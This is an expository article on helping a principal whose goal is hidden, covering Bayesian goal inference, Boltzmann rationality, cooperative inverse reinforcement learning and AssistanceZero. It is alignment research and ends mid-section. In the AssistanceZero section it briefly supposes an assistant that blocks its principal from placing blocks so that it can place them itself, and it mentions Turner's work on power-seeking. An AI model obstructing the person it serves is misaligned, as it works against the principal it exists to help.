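# Helping agents with unobserved goals under uncertainty about their rationality

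## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Helping an agent with an unobserved goal is a problem in artificial intelligence, robotics and decision theory. One agent, the assistant, tries to further the aims of another, the principal, who is usually a person. Only the principal knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the principal does or says. To do this, the assistant needs some view of how rational the principal is. An action that would be good evidence of a competent person's goal may be no evidence at all if the person acts at random, and the assistant is often unsure which kind of person it is watching.

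Suppose a person carrying a heavy box in both arms walks into a hall with two closed doors, one to the kitchen and one to the storeroom, and takes a step towards the kitchen. A helper stands close enough to open one door in time. The helper could wait to see which room the person wants, but most of the chance to help is gone once the person has reached a door and put the box down, so the helper has to act on a guess.

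*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) tested nearly this case in a computer game. Twelve graduate students crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch things such as wood, food or gold, and had to pass through a door to leave each square. Software that did not know the target tried to open the right door before each move. It cut the students' actions by 51 to 55 per cent, depending on the method. Opening doors at random would have cut them by about 25 per cent. A helper that knew the target would have cut them by 78 per cent rather than 100, because the student always opened the first door.

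### Rewards, policies and beliefs

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the person stands, which door is open), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function represents the goal by scoring states, or states and actions together, for example giving 1 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for everything else. Many versions also discount later rewards.

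A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest Q.

The person with the box faces only this problem. The helper's problem is harder because part of the state, the person's goal, is hidden from it. A decision process with a partly hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP acts on a belief, which here is a probability for each goal the person might have. In Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal version, the goal is the only hidden part of the state, and it stays fixed until the episode ends. The helper sees the world and every move the person makes.

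Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help in a hidden-goal process is, in the worst case, as hard as solving POMDPs in general, even though the uncertainty is so narrow. But their proof relies on an unusual principal, whose actions reveal almost nothing about its goal until it is too late to use the information. People fetching things tend to reveal their goals early, and then fairly simple methods do well.

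Regret measures an assistant's performance by the reward it loses compared with the best available policy, which here is usually that of an assistant who knows the goal. In the door game, regret is the gap between 55 and 78 per cent. Fern and colleagues also proved a bound on regret for an easier setting, in which the principal is competent, accepts useful help and loses nothing by ignoring other help. The assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. If the principal turns it down, the remaining goals have at most half of the earlier probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore be wrong at most three times, since three halvings leave only one goal.

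The assumption that the principal is competent matters because the assistant rules out a goal as soon as the principal does something that doesn't suit it. A single mistake could therefore rule out the true goal permanently. To tolerate mistakes, the assistant needs a model in which people sometimes make them.

### From an action to a goal

Bayes' rule turns an observed action into a new belief. For each possible goal g, the assistant multiplies its old belief by the probability that a principal with that goal would have acted as this one just did, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

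new belief in g ∝ old belief in g × P(action | state, g)

The last factor is the principal's policy, which the assistant has to assume or learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the change in belief depends on the entire policy, not just the observed action. What the person would have done with the other goal matters as much as what they did. If a table blocks the way and everyone has to walk round it on the kitchen side, a step to that side is no sign that the person wants the kitchen. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states in which different goals call for different actions. An assistant learns much less from watching people in other states.

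The most common assumption about the policy is Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from statistical physics. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b, g))

The sum runs over every action b that the principal could take in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the principal's choices follow value. When β is zero, the principal picks at random, and as β grows, it comes to pick the best action almost always. When β is negative, it favours worse actions over better ones. The parameter has no natural unit, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

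Now suppose the helper thinks the person is equally likely to have goal A, the kitchen, or goal B, the storeroom. A step towards the true goal is worth 1 and a step the other way is worth 0. The person steps towards A. Someone who wants A does this with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and someone who wants B does it with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Because the two goals started out equally likely, the helper's new belief in A is also e^β / (e^β + 1).

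| β | Assumed principal | Belief in A after one step | After a second step towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | mostly picks the better step | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | leans towards the better step | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0 | steps at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | mostly picks the worse step | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The same step makes one helper fairly sure of the kitchen and another fairly sure of the storeroom. As they watch more steps, each grows more confident and their beliefs move further apart. The steps can't show which helper is right, because a person with a β of 2 who wants A behaves identically to a person with a β of −2 who wants B. This is a small instance of the general result that behaviour does not determine a goal without some assumption about rationality.

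The difference also affects what the helper does. One natural rule, which Fern and colleagues use among others, is to calculate how much each possible act of help is worth under each goal and average those values by the belief. If opening the right door is worth 1, opening the wrong one is worth −2 (because it swings into the person's path), and doing nothing is worth 0, then the helper should open the kitchen door only if its belief in A is above two thirds. A helper that assumes a β of 2 opens the kitchen door at once. At 0.5 it waits for the second step, and at 0 it never opens a door. At −2 it opens the storeroom door. In the door game, opening a wrong door left the student no worse off than not helping, so that software never had a reason to withhold help.

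Averaging over goals can make an assistant more cautious. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared it with a rule that draws one goal at random, each with the probability the assistant assigns to it, and pursues that goal. In puzzles with doors and keys, the quickest plan for the most likely goal sometimes put another likely goal out of reach. The averaging assistant kept both reachable and was safer than the one that drew a single goal. But averaging gives little protection when the assistant's probabilities are wrong. In the one puzzle where they were inaccurate, averaging failed, while the random draw sometimes led to useful help.

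*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that an assistant can sometimes learn faster from a principal with a lower β. If people answer random questions about which of two options is better, and their β is positive, finite and known, the assistant's belief converges on the true reward function as the number of answers grows. At a β of zero the answers carry no information, but a very high β can also slow learning, because mistakes are informative. If someone always picks tea over coffee, the assistant learns little more than that they prefer tea. If they mistakenly pick coffee one time in ten, the assistant can also estimate roughly how much better tea is for them, provided it knows how prone they are to mistakes.

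### Where the ideas came from

Goal recognition has been a field of artificial intelligence since the late 1970s, according to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*. Many of the field's programs relied on a plan library, which contained every plan the observed agent might be carrying out, and searched it for plans that matched the observations.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, recast the question in terms of rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate Russell's problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to use measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, plus a model of its environment, to determine the reward function the agent is optimising.

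*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives methods for inferring a reward function when the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

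Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidates and used Bayes' rule to assign each a probability. They also stopped requiring the expert's behaviour to be flawless. They used the Boltzmann formula for the likelihood of an action and described its parameter, now usually written β, as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They tested the method on somewhat suboptimal simulated agents, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards more accurately than the earlier algorithm. Those agents were still close to competent, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works for people who make serious mistakes.

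In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made the probability of a whole route, instead of each single action, proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three equally good roads lead to a destination and two of them share the first turning, a driver who chooses turn by turn takes the separate road half the time, while one who chooses among whole routes takes it a third of the time. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, its predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance driven in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the turn-by-turn model and 43 per cent for a simple guess at the fastest route. The model can also infer an unknown destination from part of a journey. If a taxi heads west, eastern destinations become less probable,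 because driving west is an inefficient way to reach them.

Ziebart and colleagues worked mainly on prediction. Fern and colleagues combined inference with help. Their assistant initially guessed that a new user followed a Boltzmann policy, then corrected that guess as it watched the user. They defended the initial guess on the ground that the tasks were tedious but easy, like clicking through folders on a computer, so acting close to optimally took no great skill. That argument seems fair for folders but is weaker for decisions that people find hard, which are often the ones where they would most like help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then made the principal a player in a cooperative game where both players receive the principal's reward.

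Boltzmann rationality has remained in use longer than most of the algorithms developed alongside it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of a model's outputs. Developers normally treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise. *MindZero* (2026), a method for reasoning about people's mental states as they act, simulates a person with a very nearly optimal Boltzmann policy, then makes that person act at random 15 per cent of the time to look more human.

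### The goal, the planner and the principal's attitude

A single β does not distinguish between a principal's skill, noise and bias, which an assistant may need to tell apart. All three are part of the planner, the map from the principal's reward function to its policy. Boltzmann rationality is one family of planners with one adjustable number. It cannot represent a person who walks confidently to the kitchen because he wrongly thinks the storeroom is through that door. His steps are neither random nor aimed against his own goal, and no value of β describes him well across different halls. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats the principal's reward and biases as two separate sets of unknowns, and requires the assistant to plan without knowing either.

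*Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric* sets out the usual distinctions between kinds of recognition, based on how the principal regards being watched. In "keyhole" recognition the principal is indifferent to the observer and acts as it would alone. In intended recognition it cooperates, and in adversarial recognition it tries to thwart the observer. Ramachandran and Amir's model fits the keyhole case, since it assumes an expert who is only collecting reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a cooperative person often behaves differently. For example, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot the task, so a good teacher slows down, explains, and shows where the spare supplies are.

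These unknowns are hard to distinguish. Someone who wants to reach the storeroom but steps towards the kitchen may be mistaken about where the doors lead, or may be taking a detour to show the helper something. They may also be trying to trick the helper into opening the kitchen door for some other purpose. The helper should open the storeroom if the person is mistaken, but might do better to leave both doors shut if the step is a trick.

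## The assistance game

A person who knows that an assistant is watching may nod at the storeroom door, or turn towards it earlier than necessary, to show the assistant which door to open. The model of Fern and colleagues doesn't account for this, because it treats the person as part of the environment. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person chooses actions with the assistant's response in mind. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but later papers usually call it the assistance game.

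### The pieces and the order of play

In the usual notation, H marks the principal (for "human") and R the assistant (for "robot"). The game consists of:

- S, the set of states of the world, such as where the person stands and which doors are open
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the principal and to the assistant
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
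- Θ, the set of possible goals, each represented by a parameter θ
- r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the goal is θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the principal sees the goal. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward for that step, and the world moves to its next state. The assistant's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the assistant can't infer the goal from the rewards it receives.

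Some later versions of the game change who moves first. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the assistant sees the principal's action before choosing its own. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the principal see the assistant's action first.

A full plan for the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. The best pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards when the starting state and goal are drawn from P₀.

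### Why the principal teaches and the assistant learns

The shared reward gives the principal a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the game rewards neither directly. An assistant that doesn't know the goal will sometimes give the wrong help, which lowers the principal's reward. The principal can therefore benefit from giving up a little reward now if this makes later help better. The assistant gets more reward when it knows more about θ, so it has a reason to watch closely, ask questions or try something out.

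The assistant's objective is always to earn reward for the principal, whatever θ turns out to be, and it gets better at this as it learns. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should conclude that this person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the game with two older lines of work. Researchers on optimal teaching look for the examples that train a learner most efficiently, with the learner's knowledge as the goal. In an assistance game, the principal teaches only as far as teaching is worthwhile. A person who wants help carrying a box, for example, has no reason to explain their taste in music. Economists study how an employer can design incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. The assistant in this game has no desires of its own, and the two players differ only in what they know.

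A two-move game about office supplies shows how the trade-off works. The principal moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. To the principal, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The assistant initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose first that the principal ignores the assistant and makes the items that are worth most immediately. It makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if θ is above one half, and one of each only if θ is exactly one half. When the assistant sees two staples, it learns that θ is below one half. It will learn nothing more, so it should choose what is best at the average of the remaining values, which is one quarter. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90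 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

Now suppose the principal takes these responses into account. It is really choosing between 92 staples, 92 paperclips and 51 of each, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 92θ and 51. Staples and the mixed batch are equally good when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the mixed batch and the paperclips are equally good at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those two values, the principal should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for instance, one of each is worth 1.00, slightly less than the 1.02 for two staples. But the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of about 4.1.

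The assistant has no reason to change its responses after this, so each policy is a best response to the other. The principal therefore doesn't always teach best by just doing the task as well as possible, even when the assistant expects such an expert demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because the system gives them a reason to.

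Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds only about 0.27 to an expected total of 69, because a principal has to act differently only when nearly indifferent. Teaching still gives the assistant almost all the information it could use. An assistant that knew θ would switch from staples to the mixed batch at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444, and the principal's signal changes at 0.446.

Teaching made more difference in a simulation on a grid. A simulated principal steered a robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. The reward for a square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 landmarks, whose positions both players knew, but only the principal knew how much each landmark counted. The robot inferred the rewards with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of reward parameters and compared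 an expert with a teacher who chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the landmark features along the route, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect from a principal with goal θ. The first term is the reward the route earns. The second, weighted by η, is a penalty for misleading the robot about the goal.

The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the teacher also visited a second area of high reward. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that teaching cut the robot's regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 landmarks, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. In the harder 10-landmark case, the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3,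 so the robot learned mainly what it needed to act well.

This test used a simulated teacher instead of people, and the teacher's program included the robot's inference method. The teacher did best when that method assumed fairly good routes rather than perfect ones, because many reward functions share the same best route.

### Why the assistant needs only its belief

Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than planning for one agent. The assistant has a belief about the goal, the principal has to reason about that belief, the assistant has to reason about the principal's reasoning, and so on without end. Problems in which several cooperating agents each see different things are called decentralised POMDPs, and general algorithms for solving them take doubly exponential time.

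The assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information and it never changes. The principal sees everything the assistant sees, so it can calculate the assistant's belief instead of guessing at it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the principal a rule, such as "step left if you want the kitchen and right if you want the storeroom". The principal, who knows the goal, uses the rule to look up the action. This loses nothing, because the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, and the players can follow any coordinator's plan on their own, since the plan depends only on information they share.

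The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state combines a world state and a goal. The number of hidden states is |S| × |Θ|, the number of world states times the number of goals. With 100 world states and 5 goals, there are 500 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of private observations, which grows with every step.

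Any POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. The assistance game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the assistant's belief, plus θ in the principal's case. The assistant doesn't have to remember the sequence of moves. If the person with the box paused beside a table three steps ago, the assistant's belief already reflects whatever that pause revealed.

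The reduction can make the problem much larger, because the coordinator chooses among rules as well as actions. A principal with two actions has four possible rules if there are two possible goals, and 1,024 if there are ten. In general there are |A^H| to the power |Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the assistant's actions. Partly for this reason, most early work was limited to small problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies used about ten or fewer discrete reward parameters.

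### Actions as messages

Fisac and colleagues looked for a solution in which the players have no coordinator and the principal makes mistakes, because nobody can hand a person a table of rules before every step and people are not perfectly rational. They borrowed from research on how people teach each other. A good teacher chooses examples for what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner knows this and infers more from each example.

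In their version, the principal still chooses by the Boltzmann formula:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the value Q now depends on b, the assistant's belief, which the assistant updates by Bayes' rule as before. An action is worth more to the principal if it leaves the assistant better informed. But what the assistant concludes from an action depends on how likely the principal was to choose it under each goal, which in turn depends on Q. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which the principal chooses well given how the assistant interprets actions, and the assistant interprets them correctly given how the principal chooses. "Pedagogic" describes the principal, who acts partly to inform. "Pragmatic" describes the assistant and comes from linguistics, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose one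 phrase over another. Fisac and colleagues compute the equilibrium backwards from the last step of the game.

A cooking game in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows the kind of inference this allows. The principal wants either a sandwich, which takes two portions of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per round. If the principal starts with bread, a "literal" assistant, which assumes the principal is ignoring it, can't rule out either dish, since both need bread. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes, because only the soup needs them, so it infers that the principal wants a sandwich. With this understanding, the pair always finishes in two rounds instead of sometimes needing three.

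A literal assistant may be unable to learn the goal however rational the principal is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this an inference ceiling. Suppose a move is one of k equally good moves for someone with the true goal and one of m for someone with the only other goal, where every good move for the true goal is also good for the other. If b is the assistant's belief in the true goal before the move, its belief afterwards can't rise above

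m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

even if it assumes a perfectly rational principal. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape, an L, can take it at the side or on top. So k is 1 and m is 2. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in the true shape, a block at the side raises this only to 0.4, and the robot goes on to finish the L. Whenever its initial belief is below one third, the person has no move that can stop it.

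A pragmatic robot can get past this limit. A person who wanted the L and considered how the robot would interpret the move would put the block on top, because that rules out the other shape. A block at the side is therefore evidence for the other shape, even though it would also have been a sensible way to build an L. The paper proves that in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning about each other reaches an equilibrium and identifies the goal in a single step.

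Fisac and colleagues measured the gain in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair cooked the right meal.

| Simulated principal | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24 | 29 |
| β = 2.5 | 38 | 70 |
| β = 5 | 46 | 97 |
| perfectly rational | 71 | 100 |

The principal also differs between the two columns. It ignores the assistant's inferences in the literal case and teaches in the pragmatic one, so we can't tell from most of these figures how much each player contributed. A simpler example with two recipes isolates the assistant's contribution. The principal wants soup, but the assistant at first believes the principal wants salad. Under both models, the principal waits in the second turn instead of adding spinach, but only the pragmatic assistant takes the wait as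 a sign of soup. At a β of 1, neither assistant does much better than a random guess among the four recipes, even though the pragmatic one models the principal's mistakes correctly.

### Learning a reward first and acting later

The main alternative to an assistance game splits the system into two parts. One part interacts with people and forms a belief about their reward function, and the other takes that belief as given and maximises expected reward. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained on the podcast TalkRL that an assistance game can do better because a single process handles both jobs, so the assistant can plan around things it expects to learn later.

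In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so it can make the crust now, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. A system that finishes learning before it acts can't form this plan, because it can't ask a question partway through baking.

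How long the robot should wait depends on the discount factor. Suppose the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, the three fillings are equally likely, and each hour of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. An immediate guess has an expected value of one third. Waiting is worth more than that for up to ten hours, but not for eleven or more.

The second advantage is that an assistant in the game asks questions whose answers might change what it does. A household robot that instead tries to learn the whole reward function might sensibly ask when its owner likes to have dinner, but it might also ask where they would want to hide from invading aliens. The answer to the second question is part of the reward function, but the robot will almost certainly never use it. The robot can only know that if it considers its future plans while choosing its questions.

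Under Shah and colleagues' formal definitions, the assistance game is equivalent to learning a reward and then maximising it in the special case where all the communication comes before any of the action. The paperclips game is close to this case, except that the principal's two items have some value of their own. Shah also distinguishes what a system does from how developers train it. Training on human feedback could produce either kind of system.

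The goal in Alice's pie task becomes clear only after the work has begun. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models tasks like this as delayed-specification assistance games, in which the assistant can learn the true objective only after some time. The paper proves that the assistant should meanwhile keep its ability to carry out a wide range of plausible objectives. The assistant can make the crust without losing that ability, but would lose some of it by filling the pie with cherries.

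The result also helps explain a method for limiting the damage from a badly written reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot whose designers correct a mistake in its reward function. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Turner's remedy rewards the robot for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. In small simulated worlds, this made agents careful but still effective, even when the other tasks were random and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. In the game, those tasks stand in for objectives that the principal might reveal later. They can protect only the abilities that they share with the true objective.

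### What the game assumes

In the game, the principal knows θ exactly, and θ doesn't change. But real people often learn what they like by trying things, and they change their minds. For example, a person who has never eaten cherry pie can't tell the robot how much they would enjoy it.

Both players also know P₀. The assistant needs it to interpret actions, and if P₀ gives the true goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability. The principal needs it because teaching depends on what the assistant already believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that a person can calculate the assistant's belief or infer it from the assistant's behaviour, and they treat errors in doing so as part of the random noise in the person's choices.

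The game doesn't include uncertainty about the principal's rationality. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' optimal pair of policies, the principal follows its own policy perfectly. Fisac and colleagues allow mistakes, but the rationality parameter β is a known positive number, so their assistant never has to infer whether the person is systematically choosing badly.

Finally, the players have to settle on the same equilibrium, and there may be several. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a blue button and a red button, who wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object is the obvious code, but pressing it for the red object works just as well if both players use that code. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, which helps with coloured buttons but less with subtler signals.

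Some equilibria are also worse than others. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example in which a robot learns in terrain without lava and must later choose between a region with lava and one without. Half of the possible principals like lava and half dislike it, but otherwise they want the same things. The terrain has several equally good routes. If the principal picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Since the robot ignores the route, the principal gains nothing by choosing it more carefully. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so they are in equilibrium. Both would do better if one route meant "lava is fine" and another meant "avoid it", but nothing in the terrain shows which route should have which meaning. If the players adopt opposite codes, the robot chooses the wrong region every time.

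Players can develop a shared convention through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the principal and the assistant separate learning algorithms. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policy would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The guarantee applies only if the principal also follows its algorithm.

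## How assistance games are solved

The imaginary coordinator shows that an assistance game has a best pair of policies, but it is rarely a practical way to find them, because it would have to plan for every belief the assistant might come to hold. Even a game with a single exchange has a huge number of policy pairs. Suppose there are N goals, the principal has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A replies. The principal's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a reply to each action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the number of pairs as M_H^N × M_A^(M_H). With ten goals and five actions on each side, that is 5^15, or about 30 billion.

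Many practical methods simplify the problem by fixing the principal's policy in advance, usually as a model of how people behave. The assistant can then find a best response by solving an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Much of the difficulty then lies in modeling people accurately, because an assistant trained with a poor model may be useless to real people.

### Training with a simulated principal

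*AssistanceZero* takes this approach in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The principal and the assistant build a house together, but only the principal can see the blueprint. They work on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with nine kinds of block. Each correct placement or removal scores 1, and each wrong one scores -1. There are about 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't store a probability for each one. But houses have a lot in common, so the assistant can help dig the foundation while knowing very little about the house. It needs to know much more to add the decorations.

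The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. A simulated principal working alone completed 71 per cent of the house on average. A PPO assistant added almost nothing to this, and the best of many variants built only 7 per cent of the house itself. PPO easily built a house when given the blueprint, so the difficulty came from the hidden goal. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The reward was also noisy, because it included the principal's successes and mistakes, and even a sensible guess about the house could lose a point.

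Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But then the two players no longer share a reward, and the researchers warn that such an assistant might stop the principal from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero has to know what reward a move earns and what state follows. In an assistance game the reward depends on the hidden goal, and the next state depends on what the principal does. AssistanceZero therefore predicts both, using a network with four outputs, or "heads":

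- the policy head suggests actions for the assistant
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come
- the goal head gives the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- the principal head gives the probability of each action the principal might take next

To choose an action, the program simulates many futures. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws an action for the principal from its predictions, and works out the new state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it predicts are possible. It then feeds the simulated history into the network, which updates its prediction of the house. The search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by watching a little longer.

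During training, the program can check its predictions against the real blueprint and the principal's real next move, whereas PPO has to learn everything from the reward. The AssistanceZero assistant did much better than the PPO one. It built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated principal needed 158 placements and removals instead of 200. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation while helping. A version whose network couldn't remember earlier moves gave no useful help, presumably because it couldn't build up a belief from them.

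### Choosing the model of the principal

The researchers compared eight models of the principal. Two were pure reward maximisers, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which made it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three models imitated recordings of real people. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning by searching for actions that earn reward while favouring those a person would be likely to take.

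The recordings covered only 18 building sessions by five people. The person worked alone in half of them and had help in the other half from an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint. The table shows how well each model predicted people's actions, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better), and how much of a house it built alone in ten minutes.

| Model of the principal | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with a helper | House built in 10 minutes (%) |
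|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99 |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100 |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30 |
| Imitation, helped sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40 |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41 |
| Imitation and planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66 |
| Imitation and planning, helped sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74 |
| Imitation and planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75 |
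| Real people | – | – | 80 |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The pure imitators predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led them into situations that the recordings didn't cover. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to people's.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best overall. This is evidence against using a simple Boltzmann model to train an assistant for a long task. It doesn't show that planning towards a goal is a bad description of people, since the best models also planned, in addition to drawing on examples of how people build.

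The imitation models also handle differences in skill without a β. Their predictions depend on earlier moves, so a single model can represent a mixture of good and bad players and adjust to how someone has played so far. An assistant trained with such a model can in principle learn to do the same, but it has no explicit belief about the person's rationality to inspect.

With the best piKL model as the principal, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training imitated how companies build language assistants. One learned to predict the principal's next action without seeing the blueprint, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other received further training, called supervised fine-tuning, to copy the expert human helper. The first built 2 per cent of the house and the second 3 per cent, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The fine-tuned assistant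 had only nine sessions of human help to copy, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

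The assistant had therefore learned something useful about real people from a small set of recordings. But these people had a blueprint in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The experiment provides little evidence about principals who are unsure of their goal or pursue it badly.

### Learning together over many rounds

An assistant that learns alongside its principal needs no model of people prepared in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a game that the players repeat for T rounds. In each round the principal has a goal and takes one action, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper measures their joint performance by assistance regret:

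assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

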